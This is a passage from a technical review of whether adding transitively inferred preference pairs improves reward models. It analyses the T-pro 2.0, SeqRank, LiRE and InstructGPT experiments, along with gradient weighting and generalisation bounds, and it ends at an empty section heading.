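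Some of the "unseen" test instructions may have appeared in the training data in another language. The team removed near-duplicates of benchmark prompts from its training data by comparing overlapping pieces of text, which would generally miss an English prompt whose Russian translation was in the test. Such leakage would probably affect both 8B models equally, so it is unlikely to have caused the gain. A bigger problem is that the team did not report accuracy on new responses to the training prompts. If inferred pairs improved that accuracy by the same amount, they would have made the reward model better overall without specifically helping it generalise to new instructions.

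### "Beyond the first closure"

*T-pro 2.0* also reports "marginal but positive improvements" from adding inferred pairs "beyond the first closure". It gives no figures, and the remark is puzzling because a complete closure already contains every pair that can be inferred.

The team may have meant a first pass of chaining, which joins two direct comparisons at a time. That pass gives 4 of the 5 inferred pairs in a tournament with eight responses, and 11 of the 17 with sixteen. On this reading, the remark means that pairs from longer chains helped a little. However, the formula in *T-pro 2.0* for the number of pairs already includes those from longer chains.

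The team may instead have run more tournaments on the same responses with different brackets, which would allow new chains. But this would require new verdicts from the judge, so any improvement could come from the extra direct comparisons. It is hard to draw conclusions from the remark without knowing which the team did or how large the gains were.

### Follow-up work

The version of *T-pro 2.0* published at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026 reports the same scores and conclusions and adds no runs or controls. No other group seems to have published a replication.

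The closest comparison is *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (2025), a paper on reward models for role-play dialogue. The researchers collected human rankings of several responses and turned them into pairs in three ways. One used only neighbours in each ranking, such as A over B and B over C, while another used every pair, including A over C. All the reward models started from the same 8B language model and used the Bradley–Terry loss. Non-neighbouring pairs follow from neighbouring ones by transitivity, so comparing these two methods is close to comparing training with and without inferred pairs.

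*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* notes that training a reward model only on pairs of neighbouring responses in a ranking may give it too few examples of large differences in quality. It also notes that using every pair takes more computation and that many of the extra pairs may be redundant. But the annotators had ranked whole lists, so the extra pairs don't depend on chaining separate comparisons.

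## What have experiments on robot and control tasks found?

In the two main experiments on robot and control tasks, methods that infer pairs by transitivity outperformed methods that use separate pairs, given the same number of comparisons. In 2023, Hwang and colleagues' best-so-far layout raised average results by 29.0% in simulated locomotion and 25.0% in simulated manipulation. In 2024, Choi and colleagues' sorted lists raised average success on eight manipulation tasks from 54% to 75%. But neither experiment shows how much of the gain comes from the inferred pairs, because both methods also change which segments the judge compares. The results are also weak evidence about unseen instructions, because each reward model scored behaviour only on the task that supplied its training data.

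### SeqRank in simulation

Hwang and colleagues trained simulated robots in a loop. The robot acts, a judge compares short segments of its behaviour, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the robot learns to earn higher scores from that model, which produces new segments to compare. The judge was a script that always preferred the segment with the higher true reward, so its preferences were always consistent. The baseline was Meta-Reward-Net, an existing method that learns from separate pairs. The team tested it alone and with each of the two SeqRank layouts. On each task, all three versions received the same number of comparisons, from 200 for Cheetah Run to 40,000 for Humanoid Walk.

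The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten runs. The first five are locomotion tasks, measured by true reward per episode, and the other six are robot-arm tasks, measured by success rate.

| Task | Separate pairs | Each item with the last | Each item with the best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 862.5 ± 85.3 | 883.7 ± 71.9 | 907.5 ± 66.2 |
| Cheetah Run | 690.2 ± 93.2 | 715.8 ± 117.4 | 739.4 ± 100.8 |
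| Quadruped Walk | 353.5 ± 183.9 | 479.5 ± 234.7 | 728.8 ± 274.1 |
| Humanoid Walk | 114.3 ± 80.5 | 141.3 ± 34.4 | 163.8 ± 71.6 |
| Hopper Hop | 26.2 ± 37.0 | 37.3 ± 59.8 | 100.1 ± 70.7 |
| Button Press | 95.6% ± 7.6 | 97.0% ± 4.3 | 97.6% ± 5.6 |
| Door Open | 77.9% ± 41.3 | 77.4% ± 40.8 | 97.8% ± 5.0 |
| Drawer Open | 65.3% ± 41.6 | 72.0% ± 45.4 | 89.9% ± 31.6 |
| Sweep Into | 68.4% ± 35.2 | 55.7% ± 48.1 | 88.0% ± 31.0 |
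| Window Open | 55.9% ± 45.1 | 66.1% ± 36.5 | 70.7% ± 40.8 |
| Hammer | 31.0% ± 24.7 | 30.8% ± 35.4 | 48.8% ± 41.2 |

The headline gains of 29.0% in locomotion and 25.0% in manipulation compare averages across tasks. Quadruped Walk accounts for 63% of the locomotion gain, and without it the improvement is 12.9%. In manipulation, average success rose from 65.7% to 82.1%, or about 16 percentage points.

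The spreads are wide because in many runs the agent learned the task either almost perfectly or hardly at all. The best-so-far layout's gain exceeds two standard errors only on Quadruped Walk and Hopper Hop. But the layout beat separate pairs on all eleven tasks, and its average gain on the manipulation tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, so the overall improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

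Comparing each segment with the previous one produced much weaker results. It raised the locomotion average by 10.3% but the manipulation average by only 1.2%, which is far too small to distinguish from zero. On Sweep Into, it lowered success from 68.4% to 55.7%. That drop is equivalent to about one more failed run in ten and is smaller than the standard error of 19 points. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the dependence between inferred pairs may have hurt generalisation in the manipulation tasks.

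The best-so-far layout yields more inferred pairs from the same number of comparisons, so its better results are what one would expect if inferred pairs help. However, the judge also repeatedly sees the best behaviour found so far, and accurate scores for good behaviour are particularly important for improving a robot's performance. The repeated comparisons could therefore produce a gain even without inferred pairs.

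An independent test gave broadly similar results. *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared SeqRank with Meta-Reward-Net on ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the simulator that Hwang and colleagues had used for locomotion. SeqRank had the higher average reward on seven of the ten tasks, and its reward over all ten was 18% higher. Each task had only five runs, and rewards again varied widely between runs.

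The judge in this test could declare ties. On Point Mass Easy, where the robot has to move a ball to a target, it strictly preferred one segment in fewer than 5% of comparisons, which left almost no preferences to chain by transitivity. SeqRank scored 0.8 and Meta-Reward-Net 1.6, against 897 for a robot that learned from the true reward. When Liu and colleagues also trained SeqRank's reward model to give tied segments similar rewards, SeqRank scored 414.

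### SeqRank with people and a physical robot

Hwang and colleagues also asked 35 people to train a simulated cheetah to run as fast as possible. Five of them trained it from scratch with 200 comparisons, and the rest fine-tuned an existing model with 20. In the runs from scratch, the cheetah earned 47.7% more reward with the best-so-far layout than with separate pairs, and 38.6% more with comparisons to the last segment.

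Five participants are too few to measure the gain precisely. The task also suited transitivity unusually well. According to Hwang and colleagues, participants judged mainly by the distance the cheetah covered, and distances can't form a preference cycle. It is much less certain that judgements of essay quality are transitive.

Participants preferred the SeqRank layouts to separate pairs. They rated their satisfaction at 2.20 out of 5 for separate pairs, 3.00 for comparing each new segment with the last one, and 3.93 for comparing it with the best so far. They found it convenient to compare each new segment with their current favourite. This is an advantage for human labelling, whether or not the inferred pairs improve the reward model.

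In the physical test, a UR-5 robot arm had to place a block at a target position. The team first trained the robot's behaviour in simulation, then continued training on the real arm with a new reward model and 800 comparisons.

| Layout | Reward model accuracy | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | 75.8% | 34.4% |
| Each item with the last | 80.9% | 41.0% |
| Each item with the best so far | 84.9% | 50.5% |

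The accuracy figures are especially useful because they measure the reward model directly, while task success also depends on how well the robot learns from the model's scores. But the results table gives no spreads, so it is unclear how much the accuracies would vary if the team repeated the experiment.

### LiRE's ranked lists and score function

Choi and colleagues tested LiRE on a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. The reward model scores the recordings, and the robot learns from them without trying anything new. The team built its own collection because robots can do well on a popular older benchmark even when the rewards are wrong. On the new box-close task, learning from the true reward gave 93.4% success and setting every reward to zero gave 0.5%, so good results require a good reward model.

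LiRE makes two changes to the usual method. It replaces separate pairs with every pair from a ranked list, and it changes the score function, which turns rewards into a predicted preference. The usual choice, the exponential score function, gives the Bradley–Terry model. LiRE instead uses a linear score function, with rewards that are always positive:

P(A over B) = r(A) / (r(A) + r(B))

Replacing each reward r with exp(r) in this formula would give back the Bradley–Terry model.

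Suppose a judge prefers B to A with odds of 3 to 1, and C to B with the same odds. The exponential version fits these preferences with evenly spaced rewards, such as 0, 1.1 and 2.2. The linear version fits them with 1, 3 and 9, which puts much more distance between good and very good behaviour. This can greatly affect a robot that learns from the rewards themselves.

The team tested the two changes separately and together, with 500 comparisons and six runs per task. The averages below cover all eight tasks.

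| Score function | Training pairs | Box-close success | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Separate | 10.3% ± 8.2 | 40.4% |
| Exponential | Ranked list | 22.7% ± 10.4 | 45.9% |
| Linear | Separate | 11.3% ± 14.9 | 53.7% |
| Linear | Ranked list | 51.5% ± 18.5 | 74.8% |

The ranked list adds 21 points to the average with the linear score function, but only about 5 with the exponential one. Reward models for language models normally use the exponential version, so the smaller gain is more relevant here. Even the larger gain depends heavily on one task, pressing a button behind a wall, where success rose from 8.3% to 79.1%.

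The score function also complicates LiRE's most striking claim, that 200 comparisons in ranked lists beat 1,000 separate pairs. The lists averaged 66% and the separate pairs 44%, but LiRE used the linear score function for the lists and the exponential one for the pairs. With the linear function, 500 separate pairs reached 54%.

A small test with human labels was more encouraging. One of the researchers made 200 comparisons for each method on a button-pressing task. With the exponential score function, the success rate was 38.0% for separate pairs, 40.9% for SeqRank and 78.3% for LiRE. With the linear function, it was 43.3%, 74.1% and 90.7%. The ranked list helped greatly with either function, but the test covered only one task and one person's judgements.

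### List length, noise and ties

Longer lists generally gave better results. Choi and colleagues divided 500 comparisons into lists and varied Q, the maximum number of comparisons per list. At Q = 1 every pair is separate, and at Q = 500 there is a single list. All these runs used the linear score function.

| Q | Button press | Lever pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.9% | 70.2% |
| 2 | 59.5% | 69.8% |
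| 10 | 53.6% | 70.5% |
| 20 | 65.1% | 92.7% |
| 50 | 71.3% | 93.4% |
| 100 | 67.2% | 95.7% |
| 500 | 77.7% | 99.3% |

On these two tasks, at least, success rose with longer lists, even though they contain fewer distinct segments and so reduce sample diversity.

Random mistakes also did less harm to LiRE's ranked lists than to separate pairs, even though one wrong verdict during a binary search can put a segment far from its proper place and make many inferred labels wrong. The team tested this by flipping each strict verdict with a probability of up to 30%. On lever-pull, LiRE with 30% of verdicts flipped still beat separate pairs with no flips.

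But random flips are a fairly easy test, because they move segments up and down the list about equally and a reward model can average out some of the error. A consistent bias, such as the Qwen judge's preference for longer responses, would not average out.

Ties reduced LiRE's advantage more. Doubling the difference in reward below which the judge declared a tie left LiRE doing about as well as training on separate pairs in the button-pressing task. Ranked lists are most useful when the judge can make fine distinctions.

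### Where LiRE did not win

With the linear score function and 500 comparisons, LiRE averaged 74.8% and SeqRank 61.8%. With 1,000 comparisons, the averages were 82.9% and 67.5%. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to LiRE's fuller rankings. But they tested the version of SeqRank that compares each new segment with the previous one, which had done worse in Hwang and colleagues' experiments than the version that compares it with the best so far.

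The order reverses with the exponential score function. SeqRank averaged 50.3% with 500 comparisons, while LiRE averaged 45.9%, despite having about five times as many training pairs. Nearly all of the difference comes from lever-pull, so this is not strong evidence that SeqRank is better, but it does suggest that adding more inferred pairs does not reliably improve the result.

LiRE failed most clearly on the sweep task. With 500 comparisons it reached 77.5%, slightly below the 79.8% for separate pairs with the exponential score function. With 1,000 comparisons, separate pairs rose to 90.8% while LiRE fell to 75.9%. A method that chooses comparisons on which several reward models disagree reached 94.1% with 500.

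Training on the same kind of ranked list with a loss that considers ten segments at once raised success on sweep to 99.5%. This result suggests that the lists contained enough information and that the usual LiRE training made poor use of it, although the ten-segment loss did worse on most other tasks.

### How much did the inferred pairs contribute?

The most informative experiment would keep a layout's direct pairs and remove only the inferred ones. Neither Hwang and colleagues' main paper nor Choi and colleagues' paper, including its appendices, reports this experiment. Their baselines use new segments for each comparison, so the results can't separate the effect of inferring pairs from that of choosing comparisons differently.

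Setting Q = 1 in LiRE does not solve this, because every comparison then uses two new segments. The missing control would be a reward model trained only on the comparisons that LiRE makes during its binary searches.

Unequal amounts of training are another problem, as they were in the T-pro experiment. Choi and colleagues trained reward models for 300 passes through the data, in batches of 512 pairs. Five hundred separate pairs fit in one batch, which gives 300 updates. LiRE turned 500 comparisons into roughly 5,700 pairs, which need 12 batches per pass and would give about 3,600 updates.

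The team also tried 5,000 passes. The next table shows average success with the exponential score function. The update counts are estimates based on each pass covering every pair once.

| Training pairs | Passes | Approximate updates | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 300 | 300 | 40.4% |
| Ranked list | 300 | 3,600 | 45.9% |
| Separate | 5,000 | 5,000 | 56.7% |
| Ranked list | 5,000 | 60,000 | 74.6% |

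Success rose with the number of updates for both kinds of pair. Separate pairs with 5,000 updates did better than ranked lists with 3,600, so extra training could explain the whole 5-point gain at 300 passes. The 18-point gain at 5,000 passes is more impressive, but the ranked-list model again had about twelve times as many updates. With more training, the model using separate pairs might have caught up or started to overfit. The team did not test this, nor did it try longer training on separate pairs with the linear score function.

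SeqRank may have the same problem. Hwang and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis that the number of updates grows in proportion to the number of pairs. If this was also true in their experiments, the reward models for layouts with more inferred pairs also trained for longer.

### Later experiments

More recent work has not settled the question. The closest successor, *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026), used a vision-language model as the judge for three robot-arm tasks. The judge compared two images per query in some runs and ranked three, four or five in others. The team trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on all 3, 6 or 10 pairs from each ranking. The number of queries was the same in every run.

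| Images per query | Pairs per query | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| 3 | 3 | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| 4 | 6 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| 5 | 10 | 89% | 47% | 7% |

Ranking five images per query gave no consistent gain, even with ten times as many pairs. Standard errors reached 22 points with five runs per setting, so the experiments could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The judge also saw all the images in a ranking together, so the labels were not inferred from separate comparisons. Still, if extra pairs per query reliably improved results, ranking five images should have done better.

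Other researchers have used LiRE's datasets but not its ranked lists. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same recordings and tie threshold, but trains on pairs of randomly sampled segments. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also samples segments at random, with only 100 or 200 labels. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reuses LiRE's human-labelled button-pressing data to test a different method. These papers are evidence that the datasets are good, but they don't test whether inferring pairs helps.

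### One task and many instructions

SeqRank and LiRE train a separate reward model for each task, such as Drawer Open or Window Open. The model receives the robot's states and actions, with no instruction. A model trained on Drawer Open learns to recognise progress in opening a drawer. It has to generalise to behaviour that nobody has compared, but the goal stays the same.

The nearest equivalent for a language model is scoring new responses to a prompt already in the training data. The T-pro team did not report accuracy on this task. Inferred pairs could improve that accuracy by helping the reward model rank responses to familiar prompts, but they might do little to help it judge responses to different prompts.

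The robot experiments also don't test the main drawback of inferring pairs for language models, which is that the same number of comparisons covers fewer prompts. LiRE's success with long lists therefore doesn't show that the inferred pairs would make up for having fewer prompts.

Newer reward models in robotics face a more similar problem. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and describes a move from designing a reward for each task to using one model that takes a description of the task. For *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained such a model on more than a million recordings and tested it on recordings from unfamiliar scenes. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect order and around 0 for a random one, to measure how well the model's scores ordered failed, partly successful and successful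 attempts.

Training only to estimate progress gave a tau of 0.31. Adding comparisons between recordings raised it to 0.54, and including failed attempts raised it to 0.64. The labels for these comparisons came from simple rules rather than from a judge assessing each pair. For example, a successful demonstration ranked above a failed attempt at the same instruction, and a recording that matched the instruction ranked above one that showed another task.

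This is good evidence that pairs without individual judgements can help a reward model on unfamiliar tasks. But the rules use known outcomes and draw on recordings from many instructions, so they give the model information that its other training did not. Transitivity, by contrast, can only reorder responses to instructions the judge has already made comparisons for.

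## What can an inferred pair teach a model that already ranks consistently?

An inferred pair gives a reward model no evidence beyond the direct pairs, because a script derives its label from theirs. It can still affect what the model learns when training is limited, by giving some direct comparisons more weight than others and by adding parameter updates. Either could produce a real gain like the one in *T-pro 2.0*. But neither would mean that inferred pairs "enrich the preference signal", as that report suggests, if the phrase means adding information about which responses are better.

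### Why inferred pairs look redundant

A reward model that gives each response one number is transitive by construction. If its margin is m1 for A over B and m2 for B over C, its margin for A over C is

r(A) − r(C) = (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) = m1 + m2

When both direct margins are positive, the inferred margin is also positive and larger than either. The model can therefore misorder A and C only if it also misorders A and B or B and C, so an inferred pair never reveals a mistake when the model ranks both direct pairs correctly.

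The predicted probabilities are just as constrained, because adding margins in the Bradley–Terry model multiplies the odds. Suppose a model gives A a 75% chance of beating B, and B a 75% chance of beating C. Those are odds of 3 to 1 each, so the model has to give A odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance, of beating C. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) treats this built-in transitivity as a limitation, because the combined preferences of several people can contain a cycle. But because transitivity is built in, a reward model also needs no examples to learn it.

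A language model that reads two texts together and picks the better one does need inferred pairs, because it has no scores to keep its choices consistent. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, trained Llama-3-8B to choose between summaries in this way. They flipped 10% of the training labels to imitate noise, then built a second dataset by estimating a ranking from the noisy labels and listing the pairs it implied. This increased the data from 14,800 comparisons to 30,900.

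The model trained on the second dataset was more consistent, with no preference cycle in 95.4% of random sets of five summaries, up from 91.9%. But its agreement with human judgements barely changed, from 70.3% to 70.1%. The extra pairs seem to have improved only consistency, which a scoring model has from the start.

### A network of comparisons

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, make a related argument about how reward models generalise. They represent what a reward model can infer from its data as an induced Bayesian network, in which each possible response to a prompt is a node. Some links join responses that a judge has compared, and others join responses that the pretrained language model treats as related, for example because they have similar meanings. Each link carries an estimate of the difference between the two responses' rewards and a measure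 of how uncertain that estimate is.

To estimate the difference in reward between two responses that nobody has compared, one adds up the differences along a path of links between them. In one of the paper's examples, a person's reward for "Python is best language ever" is about 10 higher than for the same claim about Java, and the reward for the Java claim is about 5 higher than for the claim about C. The estimated difference between Python and C is therefore about 15. The variance of a path is the sum of the variances of its links, so each added link makes the estimate less certain.

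Qiu and colleagues argue that a reward model does roughly the equivalent of this multi-step inference once its training converges. Any comparison the model violated would keep changing its parameters, so the final scores have to fit all the comparisons jointly.

If so, a converged model already ranks A over C from the comparisons of A with B and B with C, and storing the inferred pair adds no new evidence. It may even make the model overconfident. If the two direct comparisons have equal variance, the inferred one has twice that variance, but storing it as an ordinary comparison treats it as no more uncertain than a direct one.

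The argument is limited because many reward models train for only a few passes through their data and may stop well short of convergence. It also holds the prompt fixed for simplicity, so it applies more directly to new responses to a familiar prompt than to unseen instructions.

Qiu and colleagues also ran experiments, but none tested transitive closure. Their "tree-based" data consists of responses that share opening text and then branch. For example, two answers to a maths problem might share the first two steps and differ from the third step onward. Their "chain-based" data consists of responses written independently, and "chain" here does not refer to a chain of comparisons. GPT-4 judged every pair in both datasets, each of which had about 20,000 pairs per task.

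The team then used the reward models to train language models and had GPT-4 compare the results on new prompts. The models trained with tree-based data won 74% of comparisons with the chain-based models in conversation, 63% in maths and 58% in summarising dialogue, an average of 65%. They also solved 51% of test problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, while the chain-based models solved 43%. This is good evidence that the choice of responses to compare affects the reward model, but transitive closure does not change that choice.

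### How inferred pairs change the updates

The redundancy argument describes what the data contains, but training also depends on how strongly each pair pushes the parameters. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss, which determines the update, in a form equivalent to

gradient of loss = −(1 − σ(m)) × gradient of m

where m is the margin and σ is the logistic function. The factor 1 − σ(m) is the chance that the model currently gives to the wrong order. It acts as a weight on the pair, starting at 0.5 when the scores are equal and shrinking as the margin grows.

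The gradient of the inferred margin m1 + m2 is the sum of the gradients of m1 and m2, so the inferred pair pushes the parameters only in directions the direct pairs already push them. The next table shows how much the inferred pair adds when the two direct margins are equal.

| Margin on each direct pair | Weight of each direct pair | Weight of the inferred pair | Extra push on each direct margin |
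|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.450 | 0.401 | 89% |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.119 | 44% |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.0025 | 5% |

Inferred pairs matter mainly while the model fits the direct pairs poorly. At a margin of 0.2, where the model has hardly learned the direct pairs, the inferred pair nearly doubles the gradient, but at a margin of 3 it adds almost nothing.

Multiplying the weights of the direct pairs at each step would give identical updates without inferred pairs. The multipliers in these three cases are 1.89, 1.44 and 1.05. This holds for any neural network that produces a single score, as long as each update uses the whole dataset. With small random batches, the updates match on average.

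The inferred pair also pushes the ends of the chain apart. If both direct margins were 1 and the three scores could move independently, adding the pair would increase the upward push on A from 0.269 to 0.388, and the downward push on C by the same amount. B would not move, because the pushes from its win and its loss cancel out.

Adding inferred pairs is an inefficient way to correct mistakes. Suppose the model has A above B by a margin of 2 but wrongly places B below C by 1. The inferred pair, A over C, then has a margin of 1 and a weight of 0.269. Adding it more than triples the push on the margin between A and B, which was already right, from 0.119 to 0.388. The push on the margin between B and C, which needs correcting, rises by only 37%, from 0.731 to 1.000.

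These figures sum the losses of all the pairs, whereas training code usually averages them within batches of a fixed size. If the number of updates is also fixed, inferred pairs displace direct ones. In a chain of three responses with equal direct margins, adding the inferred pair then increases the push only while its weight is more than half that of a direct pair. Its weight falls to half when the direct margins reach 0.88, where the model gives each direct label a 71% chance. Beyond that point, the inferred pair slows the fitting of the direct pairs.

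### Which comparisons gain weight

In a knockout, transitive closure gives some verdicts much more influence than others. The next table covers the eight-response bracket from earlier, in which A beat E in the final. At the start of training every pair has a weight of about 0.5, so a verdict's influence depends on how many pairs rely on it, including its own.

| Verdict | Pairs that rely on it |
|---|---|
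| A over E (final) | 4 |
| E over G (semi-final) | 4 |
| G over H | 3 |
| A over C (semi-final) | 2 |
| C over D | 2 |
| E over F | 2 |
| A over B | 1 |

The average is 2 for a first-round match, 3 for a semi-final and 4 for the final. Later rounds tend to pair responses of more similar quality, so closure initially puts extra weight on close matches, even though the responses in the inferred pairs differ widely in quality. A wrong verdict in the final would also have four times the influence of a wrong verdict on A and B.

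The inferred pair A over H depends on three verdicts, so its margin is the sum of three others, and its weight usually shrinks fastest during training. Eventually, the direct pairs with small margins have the most weight again.

The size of an update also depends on how differently the model represents the two responses. Xie and colleagues grouped pairs with nearly equal margins and found larger gradients for pairs whose representations were further apart. Responses at opposite ends of a chain may well have representations that are further apart than those of neighbours. If so, inferred pairs have more influence than you would expect from their weights alone.

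### What long training would remove

If a model can order every training pair correctly, the inferred pairs eventually stop mattering. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved this kind of result in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) for linear models, which compute a score as a weighted sum of fixed features. With the logistic loss, gradient descent tends towards the solution that makes the smallest margin as large as possible relative to the size of the weights. Only the pairs with the smallest margins determine that solution.

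An inferred pair can never have the smallest margin, because its margin is the sum of direct margins that are all positive. If every direct margin is at least 1, every inferred margin is at least 2. In the limit, a linear reward model would rank new responses the same way with or without inferred pairs. *Position* (2026), a paper on research methods in machine learning, notes that the tendency towards large margins extends to a class of deep networks.

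But training approaches this limit very slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the distance to the final solution typically shrinks in proportion to 1/log(t) after t steps, even though the loss falls as 1/t. Halving the distance reached after 1,000 steps would take roughly a million steps. They also note that Adam, an optimiser commonly used for language models, changes which solution training approaches. The result shows that inferred pairs add no lasting constraint, but it doesn't rule out a benefit in a short training run.

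With noisy labels, no model can fit every pair, and how often each pair appears may affect the scores. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry loss weights each mismatch between predicted and actual preferences by the pair's frequency. These frequencies don't affect the result if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and data is unlimited, because one set of scores fits every pair. If the model is wrong, the frequencies determine which pairs it fits most closely, and adding inferred pairs favours fitting wide gaps over narrow ones.

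Inferred labels usually fit the Bradley–Terry model if the direct ones do. If A beats B three times in four and B beats C three times in four, the pair of results that implies A beats C is nine times as likely as the pair that implies C beats A. This matches the model's odds of 9 to 1 for A over C. The calculation assumes that the comparisons are chosen in advance, which is not true of a knockout.

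Inferred pairs also can't fill gaps in the dataset's coverage. Two reward functions that disagree about a new prompt may have the same margins on all the direct pairs. They then have the same margins on all the inferred pairs too, so the inferred pairs give no reason to choose between them.

### Can reweighting alone improve a reward model?

Reweighting existing pairs, without adding any, can improve benchmark scores by several points. Xie and colleagues trained two reward models on the same 80,000 pairs, both starting from a two-billion-parameter language model. One used the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, while the other gave more weight to pairs with similar internal representations. The reweighted model scored 34.2% on RewardBench 2, compared with 30.1% for the ordinary one.

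On the five subsets the T-pro team used, Xie and colleagues' gain was 4.2 points, close to the 5.4 points the team got by adding inferred pairs. Xie and colleagues reported only one pair of runs on this benchmark, and both of their models were weak. Still, a gain of this size doesn't require new preference information.

The direction of the reweighting is less encouraging for transitive closure. Xie and colleagues gave more weight to pairs that were hard for the model to tell apart, while inferred pairs mostly join responses that differ more. Closure also increases the influence of some closely matched pairs, so the two methods aren't exact opposites, but the experiment doesn't show that closure's weights are good.

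The evidence for wide gaps is more favourable when data is scarce. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, drew N responses to each prompt and paired the best with either a random one or the worst. A larger N gave wider margins but covered fewer intermediate comparisons. In a simulation, large N was better with few training pairs. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to 10 points more accurate than N = 8.

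On real prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. If a knockout selected the best of sixteen responses, that response would have 4 direct wins and 11 inferred ones, so most pairs containing it would be inferred. The accuracy result suggests that such pairs can be good training examples.

But it doesn't show that they save comparisons. The paper gives log2(N) as the number of comparisons needed to find the best of N responses, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout. A knockout takes N − 1 comparisons, so finding the best of sixteen for 2,048 prompts would take 30,720, compared with 8,192 for the separate pairs. Keeping all the pairs from each knockout would give more than one pair per prompt, but the experiment didn't test that.

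### What SeqRank's bound implies

Hwang and colleagues address generalisation directly, with an upper limit on the reward model's expected loss on new pairs. In simplified form, it is

expected loss ≤ training loss + c × √((Δ + 1)/S)

S is the total number of training pairs, direct and inferred. Δ is the largest number of other training pairs that any one pair depends on, and c combines terms that don't change when inferred pairs are added to the same responses. The limit falls as S increases and rises as Δ increases.

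The two effects can cancel exactly. Suppose a dataset has k prompts, each with three responses, A, B and C, and direct labels for A over B and B over C. If pairs that share a response count as dependent, S is 2k and Δ is 1, so the square root is √(2/(2k)), or √(1/k). Adding A over C for every prompt increases S to 3k and Δ to 2. The square root becomes √(3/(3k)), which is still √(1/k).

If the same 2k comparisons had each covered a different prompt, the square root would have been √(1/2k), about 29% smaller. In an eight-response knockout, the same counting makes the term about 8% larger with inferred pairs than without them. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect the larger dataset to improve generalisation.

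The guaranteed bound also shrinks more slowly when each segment is compared with the previous one than when pairs are separate, by a factor of √(ln T) over T rounds of training. This is consistent with the weak results of that layout on manipulation tasks.

Hwang and colleagues' theoretical case for inferred pairs relies on the training loss, which falls in proportion to 1/U, where U is the number of updates. Inferred pairs increase U only because the analysis ties the number of updates to the number of pairs. More passes through the direct pairs would also increase U, so the theoretical advantage of inferred pairs comes mostly from extra training.

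The analysis also assumes that the judge always prefers the segment with the higher true reward, and that the reward is a linear function of the features. Under these conditions, every inferred label is correct. With a fallible judge, the extra pairs would repeat some of the judge's mistakes, which the bound doesn't account for.

### Telling reweighting from new information

Experiments could still check whether the gain matches the algebraic prediction. The three tests in the table compare a reward model trained on direct pairs with one trained on the full closure.

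| Test | Expected if the gain comes from reweighting or extra training | Expected if it comes from new information |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the inferred pairs that the direct-pair model already orders correctly by a wide margin | The gain stays about the same | The gain shrinks |
| Train both models for longer and compare each at its best point on held-out prompts | The gap mostly closes | The gap remains |
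| Give the direct pairs the extra weight that closure would give them, with equal numbers of updates | The two models perform about equally | The closure model performs better |

The T-pro experiment lacked a control that repeats direct pairs at random, which would separate the effect of extra training from that of reweighting. If a model trained on the repeats did worse than the closure model, but one trained with the weights from the third test matched it, the emphasis on particular verdicts would matter. If neither model matched it, the most likely explanation would be a difference in the data, such as responses that appear only in the inferred pairs because a filter removed their direct comparisons.

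The T-pro team has reported none of these tests. The closest evidence on longer training comes from LiRE, where the advantage of ranked lists grew with more passes through the data. This is some evidence that extra training isn't the whole explanation, although the ranked lists also used different direct comparisons, which may have been more informative.

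## Does the effect depend on the training loss?

The effect of adding inferred pairs depends heavily on the loss and on how training batches the pairs. In one case, extra pairs from rankings made a reward model overfit when the developers shuffled them into the dataset, but not when they kept each prompt's pairs together. Under another loss, adding the pair A over C pulls the scores of A and C closer together, which is the opposite of what the label means.

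### Shuffled and grouped pairs

InstructGPT's reward model, which Ouyang and colleagues trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, overfitted when the pairs were shuffled. They attributed this to repetition, since a response in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs and one pass through shuffled pairs can therefore use the same text in eight separate updates. Even with the final, grouped method, training for more than one pass quickly raised the model's held-out loss, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

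The final method treats all the pairs from a prompt as one training example:

1. Score each of the prompt's responses once.
2. Use those scores to compute the Bradley–Terry loss for every pair.
3. Average the losses, so that each prompt has the same total weight.
4. Combine 64 prompts into one batch and update the parameters once.

Ouyang and colleagues report much better accuracy and loss on held-out data with this method, though they give no figures. It also takes less compute, because scoring nine responses takes nine passes through the model, whereas processing their 36 pairs separately takes 72.

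Grouping probably changed other things besides the repetition. With 64 prompts per batch, 33,000 prompts give about 516 updates. Shuffled batches of 64 pairs would have given between 6 and 36 times as many, depending on the lengths of the rankings. Averaging also changed how much each prompt counted. Lambert points out that without it, prompts with more responses contribute more to the total loss, and a ranking of nine has six times as many pairs as a ranking of four. It is unclear how much each change contributed to the improvement.

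Transitive closure creates the same kind of repetition. In the eight-response knockout from earlier, the champion appears in three direct pairs, but in seven once the dataset includes the inferred pairs. If the larger dataset is shuffled, each pass would train on the champion's text more than twice as often. A large language model might then memorise something about that text instead of learning what made the response good.

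The InstructGPT result doesn't show that the extra pairs were useful once grouped, because Ouyang and colleagues didn't report a comparison with a reward model trained on fewer pairs from each ranking in the same kind of batches.

### Scoring a whole ranking at once

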